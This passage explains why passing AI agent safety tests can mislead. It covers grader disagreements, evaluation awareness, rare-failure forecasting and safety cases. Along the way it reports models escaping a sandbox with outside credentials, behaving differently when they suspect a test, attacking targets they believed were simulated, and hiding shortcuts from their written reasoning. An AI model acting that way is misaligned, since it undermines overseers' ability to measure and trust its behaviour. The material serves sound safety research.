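The two "unsafe" columns exclude runs that stopped before the risky point, for example because the agent couldn't log in or find a file. Those runs show a lack of skill, not safe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of the remaining runs, or about 30% of all runs. If a team upgrades to a more capable model, the agent will reach the risky point more often, so it can cause more harm overall even if its rate of unsafe behaviour at that point stays the same.

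The choice of grader reverses part of the ranking. The judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 the safest model and o3-mini the least safe, but o3-mini did less harm than Claude Sonnet 4 when scored by the script. Perhaps o3-mini, the weaker model, attempted more unsafe actions but completed fewer of them. The judge would then be right about attempts and the script about completed harm. A release gate that used only the script would still favour o3-mini over Claude Sonnet 4.

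Vijayvargiya and colleagues call disagreements between the graders rare, but they count only runs that the judge passed and the script failed. For o3-mini, the judge's failure rate is 40 percentage points higher than the script's. The graders can also disagree on individual runs when their totals match. Both give Claude Sonnet 4 a rate of 49%, yet in 15% of tasks the judge passed a run in which the script found harm. The judge often missed small but definite violations involving passwords and other credentials.

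Two experts then graded a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, agreeing with each other 94% of the time. They rated 72% of the runs unsafe, while the judge rated only 36% unsafe. The judge tended to miss unsafe actions when the agent hadn't said it was agreeing to an unsafe request. It also classified runs as stopping before the risky point twice as often as the experts did. The researchers therefore treat their published rates as lower bounds.

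An upgrade could also improve one kind of safety and worsen another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 86% of tasks with a well-meaning user, although it was among the best at refusing openly malicious users. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better with well-meaning users but worse with malicious ones. The total improved by two points, so a team that tracked only the total would have missed the decline with malicious users.

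The models are old, and the tasks are meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, so the rates don't apply to current agents or ordinary work. The grading problems are more likely to persist. A passing suite can mean that the agent behaved safely, that it never reached the point where it could do harm, or that the grader missed the violation. An agent can also pass some tasks without the ability they are supposed to test.

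### When the agent suspects a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is a serious problem for safety testing because running more trials of the same kind doesn't reveal it. An agent that follows the rules only when it suspects a test will show no violations in those trials, whether there are 300 or 3,000.

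Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how hard a good result can be to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But in a separate set of tests, described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

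These figures don't show how often the model breaks out when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose it had also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios. If suspicion made no difference, its violation rate without suspicion would be 3.1% too. If it broke out only when it suspected nothing, all the violations would fall in the other 4% of scenarios, for a rate of 0.031/0.04, or about 78%. There is no evidence that the true rate is near 78%, but the overall score can't rule it out, and running more scenarios of the same kind would only make the 3.1% more precise.

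A model may also consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a measure that comes closer to showing whether models act on it. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine audit transcripts, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. Scores were high enough to link awareness to a particular choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little idea of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether awareness made the model behave better or worse.

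In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's cybersecurity incident in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A model that believes nobody can be hurt may behave worse in tests than in real use. That belief doesn't fully excuse Mythos 5, because it also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

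The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may be the cause. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI already disagreed before Mythos 5.2 came out about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test, though both explanations could be true.

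The refund team would learn more from a comparison that changes only the signs of a test than from a larger sample. Its tasks contain several such signs, including the fixed date and simulated customers who always write politely. The team could make 100 tasks look as realistic as possible and compare the violations with those on the original versions. If there are few violations on either version, a comparison of this size would reveal only a large difference. A shadow run on real requests would remove more of the signs.

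A safety metric can also improve without the behaviour improving. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

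The refund team could make a similar mistake if its judge flagged admissions such as "I'll skip the identity check" and engineers then adjusted the prompt until the admissions stopped. The agent might still be skipping the check. The grader should therefore look for the identity check among the tool calls, as the code in Dana's task does.

### What safety tests can still contribute

A safety suite is still good at showing whether a known failure has returned. If a new prompt makes the agent skip the identity check on a particular task one time in five, 20 trials of that task have a 99% chance of catching it. Old attacks belong in the suite too, since attackers reuse them.

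Researchers can also estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate, for each of many requests, the probability that the model will produce a particular bad response. They calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, so they can estimate it even when the response is far too unlikely to appear in a few trials. They then track how the highest probability increases as they test more requests, and extend the trend to larger numbers of requests.

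Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the bad response, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −11.5. In the method's model, the logarithm moves toward zero by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests, here by a sixth. After two more tenfold increases, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests is about −8, or a 1 in 3,000 chance. A real forecast would use many more points. Jones and colleagues found that forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

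This partly overcomes the limit of 3/*n*, because it uses small differences in risk between trials that all look clean. But it assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who search for weaknesses, new permissions or a model that behaves differently outside tests. It is also easier to apply to a single reply than to an agent, which might reach the same bad outcome through many sequences of actions.

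A passing suite is probably most useful as only one part of a *safety case*. This is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The tests support some of the steps, and access limits, outside testing and monitoring support others.

| Part of the safety case | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Detect known failures and old attacks | New situations, new attacks, behaviour outside tests |
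| Forecasts of rare failures | Extend the estimate to many more requests | Any change in the kind of request or in permissions |
| Access limits | Cap the harm from rare, unforeseen or deliberate failures, even if the model behaves differently outside tests | Harm within the limits, and faults in the limits |
| Outside testing | Finds attacks and situations the team missed | Failures that the outsiders also miss, and later changes |
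| Monitoring | Detects failures in real use, including after a change | Harm done before anyone notices |

Access limits are especially valuable because they don't depend on the model's judgement. The refund shop's software can block access to an order until the customer proves it is theirs. An agent that tries to show Dana someone else's order then can't retrieve it, and the team only has to test a small piece of ordinary code. AISI applies the same principle to its own tests, whose environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after its incident, AISI tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing.

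Outside testing matters more because many companies publish no safety results. But an outside tester who uses the same kind of tasks may share the team's blind spots, and the model may recognise the outside test too.

The parts of a safety case can fail together. Suppose the model attempts a forbidden payment in one request in 1,000, the payment software stops 99% of these attempts, and a monitor catches 90% of the rest. If the failures are independent, one request in a million leads to a forbidden payment. If the monitor misses everything that the payment software misses, one in 100,000 does. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in programs that separate teams write to back each other up. These programs fail together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version.

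Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses this kind of structure to assess the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models. It argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the details of the actual training and the results of alignment tests. It separately assesses how likely sandboxing and monitoring would be to limit the harm if that conclusion were wrong. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Readers can therefore see which steps depend on the tests, but someone still has to judge how strongly the steps together support the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but complains that the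 company's decisions about risk thresholds ultimately come down to "vibes".

The refund team's safety case can be much shorter. The team might claim that version B causes no more than $15,000 of wrong payments a month, because its 200 clean trials put an upper bound of about 150 a month on forbidden payments and the software caps each one at $100. The team would have to list its assumptions, such as that customers behave like those in the test and that the agent can't get round the cap by paying the same refund repeatedly. If the shop later raises the cap to $1,000, the bound rises to $150,000 a month, even though the agent still passes every task in the suite.
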